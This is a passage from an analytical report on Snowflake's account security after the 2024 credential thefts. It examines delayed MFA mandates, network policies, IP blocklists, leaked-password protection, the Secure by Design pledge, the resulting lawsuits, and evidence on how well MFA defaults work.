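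Customers could keep creating legacy service users until the second milestone reached their accounts in mid-2026. Snowflake could have banned new ones much earlier without breaking jobs that were already running, while still giving existing programs more time.

Snowflake could also have required a network policy for every legacy service user in the meantime. It told customers that they must protect these users with one, but it seems to have left this to them, even though access tokens require a network policy by default. Some cloud services cannot give a fixed list of the addresses they connect from, but Snowflake could have handled those exceptions individually.

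The risk that the delays prolonged is hard to estimate. Cybersecurity Dive reported in December 2024 that Snowflake declined to say how many customers still used single-factor logins. Snowflake reduced the danger by automatically disabling passwords it found on the dark web, but this does not protect against stolen passwords it has not found. Each program that still used a password could remain open to the same kind of theft as in 2024.

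The work of migration probably justified giving customers until some time in the first half of 2026 to move existing programs off passwords, especially programs that depended on slow vendors. That work is a weak justification for letting customers create new password-only programs for most of that time.

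## Restricting where a login may come from

Snowflake still lets users connect from any computer or device by default, according to its *Controlling network traffic with network policies*. Customers can use a network policy to limit connections to approved addresses, but this remains optional, as it was during the 2024 thefts, and Snowflake has not made a restrictive policy the default for whole accounts.

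### How a network policy works

An administrator groups internet addresses into network rules, such as one for the company's offices and another for a reporting tool. The administrator then creates a network policy and adds each rule to its allowed or blocked list. Once the allowed list contains any ordinary internet address, Snowflake refuses all addresses of that type that aren't on the list. If an address is on both lists, Snowflake blocks it.

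The policy does nothing until the administrator activates it. Snowflake then refuses logins from addresses the policy doesn't allow and blocks further queries from anyone already connected from one. A company that discovers a theft in progress could therefore cut the thief off before working out whose password the thief has.

Administrators can activate a policy at three levels. One is the security integration, a setting that connects Snowflake to an outside application or identity system.

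| Level | What the policy covers | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Every user in the account | A user or integration policy |
| User | One person or program | An integration policy |
| Security integration | Connections made through that integration | Nothing |

The more specific policy replaces the broader one instead of adding to it. For example, a company's account policy may allow logins only from its offices. If an administrator gives one program its own policy that allows every address, a thief with that program's private key can connect from anywhere.

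OAuth complicates this order. When Snowflake issues the access tokens itself, it generally ignores the user's policy when an outside application requests a token, and applies the integration's or the account's policy instead. In 2025 Snowflake planned to do the same when the application uses the token to reach the data. Snowflake's *OAuth authentication* also describes a plan for customers whose tokens come from an outside server. They could have attached a policy to the integration for the first time, and Snowflake would eventually have ignored the user's policy for those connections.

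Snowflake removed the change from its 2025_06 bundle on 15 October 2025 and cancelled it, but introduced parts of it separately. Since 23 January 2026, according to Snowflake's *Network policies for External OAuth* (2026), customers have been able to attach a network policy to an integration that uses an outside token server. This setting, which is also optional, lets a customer restrict a vendor's tokens to the vendor's own addresses. That restriction would have made it harder to use tokens like those that Google Threat Intelligence Group reported stolen in the Salesloft Drift case.

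### Why Snowflake could require MFA but not an allowed list

Without knowing anything about a customer, Snowflake can disable a leaked password or block an address that criminals use. But writing a list of allowed addresses requires knowing which addresses the customer's offices use, whether its staff work from home, which contractors log in, and which outside products connect to its data. Snowflake can see where past connections came from, but it cannot tell which of them the customer wants to allow.

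MFA requires very little of this knowledge. Each person supplies their own phone or passkey when enrolling, so Snowflake can apply the same rule to every customer. Snowflake must still know which users are people, but it can treat unlabelled users as people and let the customer relabel any that are not.

Mistakes in an allowed list can also do more damage. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes recommended security settings, advises customers to have an account-level policy, because without one a thief can use leaked credentials from anywhere. But Tenable's *3.1 Ensure that an account-level network policy has been configured*, which reproduces the recommendation, warns that a wrong list can keep staff from working and break automated jobs and integrations. Administrators can also lock themselves out and have to ask Snowflake to restore their access. Snowflake reduces this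 risk by rejecting an account policy that excludes the address of the administrator activating it.

| Control | What someone has to know | Who knows it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA for password logins | Which users are people | The customer, though Snowflake can assume it | Mandatory once the rollout reaches the account |
| Disabling leaked passwords | Which passwords have leaked | Snowflake | Mandatory |
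| Blocking high-risk addresses | Which addresses attackers use | Snowflake | Mandatory |
| Blocking low-risk addresses | The same, and whether the customer's own staff use them | Partly Snowflake, partly the customer | Default |
| Network policy for access tokens | Where the token's user connects from | The customer | Default |
| Network policy for the whole account | Where everyone connects from | The customer | Optional |

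Snowflake maintains built-in rules that can supply part of an allowed list. They contain the addresses of several popular products, including Tableau, Power BI and GitHub Actions, and Snowflake updates them when the vendors change their addresses. In July 2026 it added five more Microsoft products, according to Snowflake's *Built-in network rules for additional Microsoft applications* (2026). The built-in rules save customers a lot of maintenance, but customers still have to choose the ones they need.

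The built-in rules also offer weaker protection than a list of a company's own addresses, because many customers of the same product connect from the same addresses. Anyone with a GitHub account can run programs on GitHub Actions, so a thief could use it to connect from an address that the Snowflake customer has allowed.

Snowflake also offers a tool that drafts a policy from an account's past connections. The tool became generally available on 13 March 2026, according to Snowflake's *Network Policy Advisor* (2026). The administrator can then simulate the draft to see which connections it would block. Snowflake's *Network policy advisor* concedes that policies "can be difficult to design correctly" and says that the tool does not judge whether an address is correct or safe. If a thief has already been logging in, the draft could include the thief's address, and probably only someone who knows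 the customer company would notice.

Past connections are an imperfect guide to which addresses to allow, even when all of them were legitimate. DataHub, whose data catalogue connects to Snowflake, warns customers that the addresses in their logs may be incomplete or change over time. According to Posit's *Network policies*, customers who run Posit's data analysis tools inside Snowflake may have to run a short script to find the tools' addresses, add them to a policy, and check them again from time to time. Customers who set policies for individual users also have to attach the new policy to the OAuth integration, or logins fail. Where possible, Posit recommends avoiding these steps by using a feature that keeps the traffic inside Snowflake's network.

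So Snowflake had good reason not to impose lists of allowed addresses on whole accounts, but it has less reason not to impose them on programs. Programs generally connect from different address ranges than people do, according to Tenable's *3.2 Ensure that user-level network policies have been configured for service accounts*, and they don't travel. If a program has connected from the same two addresses for a year, a policy that allows only those two is unlikely to break anything. Snowflake's tool can already draft a policy for a single user, and Snowflake could make such drafts the default for programs whose addresses stay the same, after a warning period and with a way to opt out.

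### Blocking known bad addresses

Snowflake checks every connection against a list of suspicious addresses, through a service called Malicious IP Protection. It compiles the list from data supplied by outside security companies. Snowflake's *恶意 IP 防护*, from the Chinese edition of its documentation, gives four categories:

- **Anonymous VPNs.** A virtual private network (VPN) passes a user's traffic through its own servers, so that Snowflake sees the VPN's address instead of the user's.
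- **Anonymous proxies.** These servers also connect on a user's behalf and hide where the user is.
- **Malicious behaviour.** These addresses have links to malware or to attacks such as automated password guessing.
- **Tor exits.** These are the last computers that traffic passes through on Tor, a network designed to conceal its users' locations.

Snowflake also rates each address as high or low risk. At first it blocked only high-risk addresses, according to its *Malicious IP Protection*, but it now blocks both kinds by default. Snowflake's *Malicious IP Protection updates* (2026) explains that customers have been able to opt out of blocking low-risk addresses since 23 January 2026, in case the service was shutting out legitimate users. The service is therefore no longer quite "always-on" for low-risk addresses, though Snowflake's *What's New in Security* describes it that way. Customers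 cannot opt out of blocking high-risk addresses.

An account administrator can opt out of a category for one user or for the whole account, according to Snowflake's *SYSTEM$OPT_OUT_MALICIOUS_IP_PROTECTION_BY_CATEGORY*. The single-user option is much safer because it lets an analyst who relies on a commercial VPN keep using it without allowing everyone else's credentials to work through it too.

It is unclear how this service would have treated the 2024 thieves' logins. *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* (Pernet, 2024) reports Mandiant's finding that the thieves reached the victims' accounts mainly through two commercial VPN services, Mullvad and Private Internet Access. Both could fall into the anonymous VPN category, but Snowflake's documentation does not name the services on its list. Snowflake's rating of them is also uncertain. One of its sample log entries shows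 an anonymous VPN address rated as high risk, but its instructions for opting out use the VPN category as an example, so the category probably also contains some addresses that are not rated high risk.

If those addresses had been on the list, Snowflake would have refused the thieves' first attempts. The thieves would probably then have looked for another route. Computer Weekly reported that they moved the stolen data through servers rented from Alexhost, a Moldovan company, so they could have tried logging in from a rented server too. A newly rented server with no history of abuse might well have been missing from the list.

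Malicious IP Protection would therefore probably have slowed the campaign without ending it. A blocklist works only against addresses already identified. Snowflake published almost 300 suspicious addresses from the campaign, according to Pernet, but only after the thefts. An allowed list would have blocked them before anyone identified them, except any the customer had approved for another reason.

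### Disabling leaked passwords

In late 2024 Snowflake launched leaked password protection, a service that looks for customers' passwords in stolen data. Snowflake gets reports of leaked passwords from threat intelligence companies, identifies each password's user, and checks whether the password still works. If it does, Snowflake removes it from the user's account and blocks that user from reusing it.

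Snowflake then emails the user and the administrator, who has to send a link for setting a new password. The user can still log in by other methods, such as SSO. Snowflake's *Leaked password protection* says the service covers every type of user and customers cannot turn it off.

Because the service covers programs, it can stop a nightly job without warning. Snowflake evidently preferred a broken job to an exposed account, which is easy to defend when Snowflake has just confirmed that a leaked password works.

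Leaked password protection would probably have hindered the 2024 thieves more than Malicious IP Protection would have, because Mandiant found that credentials for most of the accounts they used had leaked earlier. If Snowflake had been receiving the same infostealer logs, it could have disabled many of those passwords months or years before the thefts.

But Mandiant was looking back at accounts it already knew about. Snowflake would have needed the right logs in its feeds before the thieves used them, and its suppliers may not see everything that criminals sell privately. The service also doesn't protect against a password used within a day of being stolen. It might have greatly reduced the number of victims, but it probably wouldn't have protected everyone. Snowflake also recommended turning on MFA and network policies.

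### The network policy that access tokens require

Programmatic access tokens are the one notable case where Snowflake requires a network policy by default. A program cannot create or use a token unless a policy covers the program. A person can create a token but cannot log in with it until a policy covers them, although an administrator can temporarily suspend this requirement.

Because a token works without a second factor, the policy may be the only thing that stops a thief from using a copy elsewhere. The requirement also means that the customer, rather than Snowflake, must list the allowed addresses before using the token.

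Some vendors help their customers set these restrictions correctly. Google Cloud's *Configure network policies for Snowflake transfers* lists the addresses that Google's data transfer service connects from, so that customers can allow only those. When a customer's token fails, Okta tells the customer to check that their policy includes all the Okta addresses it needs.

Other vendors have published instructions that satisfy the requirement without restricting anything. Infisical, which makes software for managing passwords and keys, gave customers a ready-made policy that allowed 0.0.0.0/0, meaning every IPv4 address, with the comment "Allow access from any IP". Infisical now tells customers to replace this with its real addresses in production, but the example still works if they don't.

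The Infisical policy can also undo protection that a customer already has. The instructions attach it to the individual user, so it overrides any stricter policy on the account. Even if a company allows logins only from its own offices, anyone holding the token for this program, which manages other credentials, could log in as it from anywhere.

Customers can also waive the check altogether. According to Snowflake, an administrator can choose between three settings in an authentication policy:

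| Setting | Must a policy cover the user? | Does Snowflake apply an existing policy to the token? |
|---|---|---|
| ENFORCED_REQUIRED (the default) | Yes | Yes |
| ENFORCED_NOT_REQUIRED | No | Yes |
| NOT_ENFORCED | No | No |

AtScale, which sells data modelling software, tells customers to choose NOT_ENFORCED because its product connects from changing addresses. It suggests applying this setting to the relevant service accounts or to the entire account, and says that this "maintains security". That claim is doubtful, especially for the entire account, because tokens unrelated to AtScale could then also work from anywhere.

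Nobody can keep an allowed list accurate if the addresses keep changing, but AtScale's customers could at least limit the waiver to the one user that needs it. Part of AtScale's product runs in Snowflake's own container service, and Snowflake now offers a network rule that admits programs there by name instead of by address. That rule might remove some of the need for a waiver, though AtScale also relies on an outside service for its connections.

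These examples come from only two vendors, and there appears to be no public count of how many customers have allowed every address or waived the check. But they show how easily a customer can meet the requirement in form only. The person setting up a new product usually wants it working quickly, and allowing every address is the fastest way to do that.

Snowflake's *Trust Center* says that the company's scan based on the CIS benchmark reports a missing account-level policy but does not evaluate whether the policy allows the right addresses, so a policy that allows the whole internet could pass. According to Snowflake's *Security*, until a change in 2024, a customer could delete a policy and leave its name in the account's settings, after which Snowflake let all traffic through. Snowflake now prevents customers from deleting a policy that is still in use, and sends daily emails about any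 missing policies until somebody fixes them.

Snowflake could close the simplest loophole in the same way. It could refuse to count a policy towards the token requirement if the policy allows 0.0.0.0/0, which restricts nothing, or covers most of the internet. Snowflake cannot know which addresses a customer should allow, but it can still identify policies this broad. A customer could still choose the waiver, but an auditor would then find an explicit exception instead of a policy that only looks like protection.

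## The Secure by Design pledge and the division of responsibility

Snowflake presented its December 2024 deadline for ending password-only logins as part of its commitment to the Secure by Design pledge, but the pledge commits signers to much less. Before signing, Snowflake had already announced a plan to require stronger controls, so the plan must have had another origin.

### What a company promises

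CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* is a voluntary commitment for makers of business software, including cloud services. Companies that sign it promise to make a good-faith effort over the following year to work towards seven goals. One goal, as worded at the pledge's launch, is that a company should "within one year of signing the pledge, demonstrate actions taken" to measurably increase the use of MFA across its products.

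A company can meet the pledge's MFA goal by turning MFA on by default, supporting SSO in the basic version of its product, or showing reminders, which CISA compares to the chime for an unfastened seat belt. CISA accepts either a change in the product or a change in what customers do. The company does not have to make MFA mandatory, and a dismissible prompt like the one Snowflake introduced in July 2024 fits CISA's examples.

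The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA neither enforces it nor verifies that companies keep it. A company that makes measurable progress should publish how it did so within the year. If it makes none, CISA encourages it to report what it tried and what got in the way. The pledge probably works mainly through publicity, because customers and journalists can ask a company a year later what it has done.

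Snowflake signed the pledge after the thefts, between 9 July and mid-September 2024. It described the July MFA policy as recent when it announced the signing, and wrote in its September post about default MFA that it had "recently signed" the pledge. The pledge's one-year period therefore ended for Snowflake between July and September 2025.

By then Snowflake had turned MFA on by default in new accounts and added support for passkeys and authenticator apps, which seems enough to meet the pledge's goal. But many users of older accounts could still sign in to Snowsight with only a password. Snowflake could meet the goal and still miss the August 2025 date it had announced under the pledge.

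### Snowflake's account of its progress

In June 2025 Snowflake published an overview of its progress and plans for all seven goals. The table lists the goals alongside what Snowflake describes on its Security Hub, a web page for customers, and in its signing announcement. A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, and HackerOne is a company that connects businesses with security researchers.

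| Goal | What companies work towards | What Snowflake describes |
|---|---|---|
| MFA | More customers using MFA | MFA by default, more login methods, and a date for ending password-only logins |
| Default passwords | Fewer passwords that are the same across a whole product | New passwords of at least 14 characters that match none of the user's last five |
| Classes of vulnerability | Fewer flaws of an entire type | A process for handling individual flaws |
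| Security patches | More customers with up-to-date software | A patch and a security advisory for each flaw its policy covers |
| Vulnerability disclosure | A public policy that lets outsiders test products without fear of legal action | A disclosure policy and a private programme with HackerOne |
| CVEs | Prompt and accurate entries | Entries for software it distributes through open-source channels |
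| Evidence of intrusions | Logs and other records that help customers investigate | The Trust Center, on by default, which checks for MFA and network policies |

The numbers here are deadlines and password rules, and they don't measure results. CISA suggests that companies publish the share of users with MFA over time, broken down by type of user and type of MFA. That share would be the most useful number for judging Snowflake's progress, because it would indicate how many people a thief could still impersonate with a stolen password. Snowflake declined to give a similar figure in December 2024.

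Some of the entries also fit their goals only loosely. CISA defines default passwords as ones shared across a product, such as the factory password on a router, but Snowflake's length rule applies to passwords that users choose. The Trust Center can warn a customer about a weak setting. However, a company investigating a theft needs records of who logged in and what they read.

The difference over CVEs could matter more. Under the pledge, companies should issue a CVE for any serious flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, even if customers have nothing to install. Snowflake's policy, as summarised on its Security Hub, covers software it distributes through open-source channels, so it does not seem to require a CVE for an exploited flaw in Snowflake's own servers.

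The patch goal is easier for a cloud company. Snowflake can patch its own servers, and CISA lists this as one way to meet the goal because it spares customers the work.

### From shared responsibility to "shared destiny"

Cloud companies commonly use a shared responsibility model, in which the provider secures the platform and each customer secures its own accounts and settings. Snowflake relied on this division when it signed the pledge. It wrote that the thefts had affected only customers whose credentials had leaked and who had not set up MFA or network policies. It added that it had offered free MFA since June 2015 and supported network policies since 2016.

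Cost therefore did not keep customers from using MFA, but for most of those nine years administrators apparently had no simple way to require it.

Soon after the December 2024 announcement, Snowflake said it was moving from shared responsibility to "a shared destiny model", in which it would "take a more proactive role to help customers secure their accounts". The measures it listed were more MFA methods, alternatives to passwords for programs, the end of password-only logins, and more monitoring for suspicious activity. The table shows which duties had moved by late 2026.

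| Duty | Spring 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a password login needs a second factor | Customer | Snowflake, once the rollout reaches the account |
| Finding and disabling leaked passwords | Customer | Snowflake, for the leaks it finds |
| Blocking addresses that attackers are known to use | Customer | Snowflake |
| Choosing which addresses to allow | Customer | Customer |
| Requiring a second factor for SSO | Customer | Customer |
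| Protecting and replacing private keys | Customer | Customer |
| Deciding which data each user can read | Customer | Customer |
| Encrypting stored data | Snowflake | Snowflake |

A Snowflake customer that neglects its settings entirely is much safer in late 2026 than it was in spring 2024, at least against someone with an old password.

"Destiny" is still too strong a word for Snowflake's model. If a thief steals the data in a customer's account, the customer has to notify the people affected and may have to compensate them, and Snowflake's post doesn't offer to share that cost. Customers have less responsibility than before, but they still have some. In June 2025 Snowflake described the model as including "empowering our customers to meet their own security goals and responsibilities".

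### Why Snowflake made MFA mandatory

In late 2025, Snowflake described MFA by default in Snowsight as building on the Secure by Design pledge and on its commitment to a shared destiny. The thefts, the lawsuits that followed, and similar moves by other cloud companies are also plausible causes of the change, and the order of events helps to distinguish them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Amazon Web Services says it will require MFA for privileged accounts from mid-2024 |
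| May 2024 | CISA launches the pledge, and Snowflake learns of the thefts |
| 7 June 2024 | Snowflake says it is developing a plan to require MFA or network policies |
| 13 June 2024 | Consumers file a class action against Snowflake in Montana |
| July to September 2024 | Snowflake signs the pledge |
| August 2024 | Microsoft announces mandatory MFA for all sign-ins to Azure, its cloud platform |
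| November 2024 | Google Cloud says it will require MFA by the end of 2025 |
| December 2024 | Snowflake promises to end password-only logins by November 2025 |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Snowflake Pledges to Make MFA Mandatory* (2024) reports the other companies' announcements. The note *Commitments and Contingencies* in Snowflake's annual report gives the date of the class action.

The thefts best explain the original plan. Snowflake announced it in an update about the investigation, before the Montana lawsuit and before signing the pledge. The company's lawyers may well have expected lawsuits by then, but only because of the thefts. Customers' trust must also have been at stake, since Snowflake's business depends on companies handing over their most sensitive records.

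The pledge may have influenced Snowflake's December promise, which covered every password-only login and set dates, whereas its June plan allowed either MFA or network policies. Snowflake had promised to document its progress, which gave it a reason to publish a schedule. But the pledge did not require one this strict, and Snowflake had reasons to credit a voluntary commitment instead of a theft over which people were suing it.

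The influence of other cloud companies is hard to separate from the pledge's. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft were among the first 68 signers, according to Industrial Cyber's *68 software manufacturers commit to CISA's Secure by Design pledge*. But Amazon had announced its MFA requirement the year before, so a large provider could decide to impose one without the pledge or a theft on this scale. Microsoft and Google announced theirs after the Snowflake thefts, which may have influenced them too.

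By December 2024 Snowflake would have looked out of step if it had kept MFA optional. It might have reached the same policy a year or two later without the thefts, but the timing doesn't show whether it would have. Despite these pressures, Snowflake postponed the deadline twice in 2025, while the lawsuits were under way and its year under the pledge was running or had just ended.

### What the courts have decided so far

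The division of responsibility is also a central dispute in the American litigation over the thefts. By October 2024, the plaintiffs had 45 cases in eight federal districts, with 34 more that might join them. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2024) sent them to one judge, Brian Morris of the District of Montana, for pretrial proceedings. The plaintiffs allege that the thieves took personal information about more than 500 million people.

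Snowflake opposed combining the cases. It argued that the breaches were distinct, each involving one client's own login details, so issues particular to each company would outweigh the common ones. This is close to a legal version of the shared responsibility model, under which each theft would be the customer's own failure and there would be little reason to try the cases together.

The panel disagreed. It found that the cases shared important questions, including whether weaknesses in Snowflake's security practices had contributed to the thefts. Most plaintiffs had pointed to the company's MFA policies. The panel also noted "unresolved questions on the parameters" of the shared responsibility model and how Snowflake had applied it. Among the customers, AT&T wanted the cases combined, while Advance Auto Parts sided with Snowflake.

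Snowflake then asked Morris to dismiss claims by the consumers and by a separate group of financial institutions. According to *Commitments and Contingencies*, he refused on 28 and 29 October 2025. MLex's *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward* (2025) reports that the surviving claims include some under consumer laws in California, Montana and Massachusetts. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) adds that the consumers had shown standing, a sufficient personal stake to sue.

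Parents and students from the Los Angeles school district could also continue with negligence and consumer protection claims. According to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025), Snowflake's attempts to dismiss the education and financial claims "largely failed", so Morris may have narrowed those claims slightly. Grande (2025) reported in *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach* that Ticketmaster and the online lender LendingTree also remained in the litigation.

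These rulings are a setback for Snowflake, but they don't establish that it did anything wrong. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Snowflake can still argue that its customers were at fault, but it now needs evidence.

Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025) reports that two Snowflake customers agreed to settle, Advance Auto Parts for $10 million and the retailer Neiman Marcus for $3.5 million. In December 2025, at the joint request of Snowflake and the Advance Auto plaintiffs, Morris also permanently dismissed those plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake (US District Court for the District of Montana, *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs*, 2025). The court's page *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation* lists a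 matching order for Neiman Marcus.

By early October 2026, a federal judge in Texas had given final approval to a much larger settlement by AT&T, for $177 million, according to Law360's *AT&T Users' Attys Score $59M, $177M Data Breach Deal OK'd*. It covers two data breaches, only one of which, the theft of call and text records, involved AT&T's Snowflake account.

In its annual report of March 2026, Snowflake said it could not estimate a possible loss and intended to defend itself vigorously. It also faces a class action in British Columbia.

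The Montana case has since moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. By early July 2026 a federal judge had ordered Ticketmaster to produce material about its investigation of the theft and its spending on security. The judge also fined it $5,000 for "discovery abuses", according to Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL*. The material from Ticketmaster could be valuable in judging how diligent customers were, because it may show what one of the largest victims knew about its login settings and what it spent on them.

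In October 2025 Morris also refused to send the claims against LendingTree to private arbitration, as Bloomberg Law's *LendingTree Barred From Arbitrating Snowflake Data Breach Claims* (2025) reported. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had agreed by early November 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL* explains that the design of the companies' websites meant users had not really agreed to the terms. That ruling concerns consent to a contract, not security. No court appears to have decided whether Snowflake should have required MFA before the thefts, or how to divide blame between Snowflake and its customers.

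Shareholders have also challenged the shared responsibility model. In a lawsuit filed on 22 May 2026, they allege that Snowflake misled investors by describing customers as solely responsible for their own security, even though its systems made some important protections hard to adopt. They also allege that the court in the Montana case rejected Snowflake's argument that it had no duty to protect customers from a breach.

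The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on the liability of company directors and officers, is sceptical of the suit. It calls the complaint "scattershot" and its timing a little stale, and notes that the security failures seem to have been the customers'. But the allegation that Snowflake impeded its customers deserves some weight, given how hard it was for them to require MFA before July 2024.

### The pledge in 2026 and binding rules

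In January 2026 CISA was still inviting companies to sign the pledge, which by then had hundreds of signers. The pledge remained voluntary, and CISA still did not verify what companies did. The open invitation is only weak evidence that the programme was active, since CISA could leave it up while doing little to follow up on old promises.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is a much stronger rule. Manufacturers must give software and connected devices sold in the EU secure default settings, except for some products tailor-made for a business customer. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As adopted, the Act's main requirements apply from December 2027.

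However, the Act probably does not apply to Snowflake's main service. It covers a manufacturer's remote data processing when a product needs it to work, but cloud services sold on their own generally fall under another EU law, the NIS2 Directive. NIS2 requires cloud providers to manage risks to their own systems, using MFA where appropriate, but does not clearly require them to impose MFA on customers.

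The Cyber Resilience Act may cover the Snowflake software that customers install, such as drivers and the command-line tool. But secure settings in a driver would do little good if Snowflake's servers still accepted a password alone from other software. Snowflake could therefore probably relax its MFA rule without breaking either the pledge or the Act, though it would struggle to justify the decision to its customers or a jury.

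## Whether defaults protect more than customer diligence does

There is good evidence that a second factor stops thieves who already have the password, and that many customers would go without one if Snowflake didn't require it. Across thousands of customers, how many accounts thieves can open with stolen passwords therefore probably depends more on Snowflake's settings than on customers' diligence. But a customer that already requires MFA gains almost nothing from Snowflake's requirement.

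### What makes a control decisive

A control is decisive if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. Suppose a thief uses an analyst's stolen password to log in to an account with no MFA and no network policy. MFA is decisive if adding it alone would have kept the thief out. A network policy or a new password could also be decisive.

Several controls can therefore each be enough to prevent the same theft. Even if Snowflake could have prevented a theft by requiring MFA, the customer may have been able to prevent it too.

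The answer also depends on whether the goal is to protect one customer or to limit how many customers an attack reaches. A customer that turns on MFA may save its own data, but this hardly changes how many customers a campaign like the one in 2024 reaches, and only Snowflake could change the setting for all of them.

A correct password was enough in the Snowflake thefts, though many break-ins at large companies may involve several weaknesses. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a progress report on its own security programme, argues that attackers usually chain weaknesses together and that the most serious failures "rarely come from a single missing control".

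The case for defaults has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A second factor stops most logins with stolen passwords.
2. Many customers will not turn it on when the choice is theirs.
3. A default or a mandate gets most of them using it.
4. So the platform's setting largely decides how many accounts are open to a thief with stolen passwords.

The conclusion also needs an assumption that is easy to overlook, which is that the setting covers every way of logging in.

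### How often a second factor stops a stolen password

The most detailed study of business accounts comes from Microsoft, which sells login security and so has an interest in the result. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) examined accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022 in Microsoft's identity system for organisations. Specialists reviewed the logs of a sample of these accounts to decide whether an intruder had got in.

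The researchers then estimated how many break-ins the specialists had not seen, with a method epidemiologists use for under-reported events. They concluded that intruders had got into 0.0079% of all accounts with MFA and 1.0071% of those without it. On these figures, MFA reduced the risk by 99.22%.

That result depends heavily on the extrapolation. The specialists confirmed 1,525 break-ins to accounts with MFA and 15,195 to accounts without it, a ratio of about 1 to 10. The method in effect multiplied the first number by 39 and the second by 466, which widened the ratio to about 1 to 119. The adjustment may be right, since break-ins to accounts without MFA could be easier to miss, but a mistake in the multipliers would change the result a lot. The study was also observational, and organisations that use MFA probably take more care in other ways, which may explain some of the difference.

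A smaller part of the study is closer to what happened at Snowflake. Of 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked, 7,861 had MFA and were attacked with the leaked password. MFA stopped 98.56% of these attacks. Since all the attackers had the right password, the victims' password habits can't explain the result. Text-message codes failed 1.66% of the time, and Microsoft's authenticator app just under 1%.

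Extra login checks might not stop a determined thief. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, in which such checks stopped all automated attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. The people who robbed Snowflake's customers knew the accounts were valuable, so if Snowflake had required login codes, some of them might have tricked users into giving up those codes.

Newer figures from Microsoft are similar. Microsoft (2025) says in its Digital Defense Report that MFA blocks over 99% of unauthorised attempts even when the attacker has a valid password. The same report describes an attack on 12.2 million accounts in which MFA stopped only 1.5% of the login attempts. Microsoft blames this on low adoption, but the 1.5% figure is hard to interpret because 45% of the attempts used a wrong password and would have failed even without MFA.

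Results from real rollouts are less impressive. Google began enrolling people in MFA automatically in 2021, and *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported 50% fewer compromised accounts among the more than 150 million people enrolled. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reported that organisations using Microsoft's default settings suffered 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customers as a whole.

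These lower numbers are compatible with the 99% figures because they measure something different. Google counted compromised accounts of every kind, presumably including those where the thief never needed a password. Its users also already had some protection, because it had been checking suspicious logins for years. Microsoft compared its default users with a population in which many organisations already had MFA. The leaked-password result of 98.56% is probably the best guide to protection against a thief who has only a working password. Google's 50% is a reason to expect a smaller benefit for account security in general.

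### How many people turn it on by themselves

Few people used MFA when it was optional. Google had offered it for Gmail since 2011, but under 10% of active accounts had turned it on, according to a Google engineer cited in Dark Reading's *Less than 10% of Gmail Users Employ Two-Factor Authentication* (2018). GitHub, where software developers store and share code, said that about 16.5% of its active users used MFA when it announced a mandate in May 2022. The figure was 6.44% at npm, GitHub's library of reusable code, according to GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer*.

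Business users were no more diligent. Weinert (2020) wrote in *Introducing security defaults* that, despite heavy promotion, only about 9% of users in organisations ever encountered MFA, even by Microsoft's most optimistic measurement. He thought most small customers just wanted their email to work and "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked".

Customers may not turn on multi-factor authentication themselves, even after an attack. Duo's *Two-Step Verification or Two Factor* cites research by Google and the University of California which found that only 3.1% of people who had recovered a hijacked Gmail account then turned on a second factor.

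More recent business figures are much higher. ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day* reports that 41% of Microsoft's enterprise customers used MFA in 2024. Swif's *MFA statistics* cites an Okta study which found that in 2025, 77% of users had MFA in organisations with 1,250 to 3,999 employees, and 71% did in those with 4,000 to 19,999.

Okta's customers have already paid for an identity system, so they are likely to be more careful than average. But many of Snowflake's customers are large companies with identity systems of their own, and they may be more like Okta's customers than like Gmail users. Fewer than nine in ten Snowflake users might therefore ignore MFA if the company only recommended it. Even if only one in four did, a thief with a long list of stolen passwords would still find many accounts without MFA.

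### What changes after a default or a mandate

GitHub has published the clearest results. In March 2023 it began requiring MFA, first for the developers whose accounts could do the most damage if hijacked. Nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement that year enrolled, according to *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024).

The jump from 16.5% to 95% overstates the effect somewhat, because the first figure covers all active users and the second covers only those GitHub told to enrol. Important developers may have been keener on MFA from the start. Among all active contributors, including people the mandate didn't cover, adoption rose by 54%, but GitHub doesn't give the starting level.

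Microsoft's experience is better evidence about defaults, because its customers could opt out. In October 2019 it began giving new customers a package called security defaults, which asks everyone to register for MFA and blocks older programs that don't support it. By January 2020 more than 60,000 new organisations had the package and over 5,000 others had chosen it. Weinert reported that only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to write their own rules in Conditional Access, a more flexible Microsoft tool.

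Later customers behaved much like the early ones. Microsoft switched security defaults on for 20 million customers on free plans and says that 94% keep them. That figure counts organisations that left the setting on rather than people who use a second factor, but it shows that few customers object to MFA strongly enough to turn it off.

Microsoft at first applied its new default only to organisations that joined in or after October 2019. In mid-2022, it started extending the default to older customers that had never changed their security settings. Snowflake's default of October 2024 also covered only new customers, so introducing it a year earlier would have protected only those who joined during that year.

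A default can also protect less than its name suggests. Google's *The past, present and future of authentication* says that more than 70% of regularly used accounts benefit automatically from a second factor, but Google asks for it only when a login looks suspicious. This spares people a lot of trouble, but the protection then depends on Google noticing the thief, and Microsoft lists imitating a user's usual location among the tricks attackers now use.

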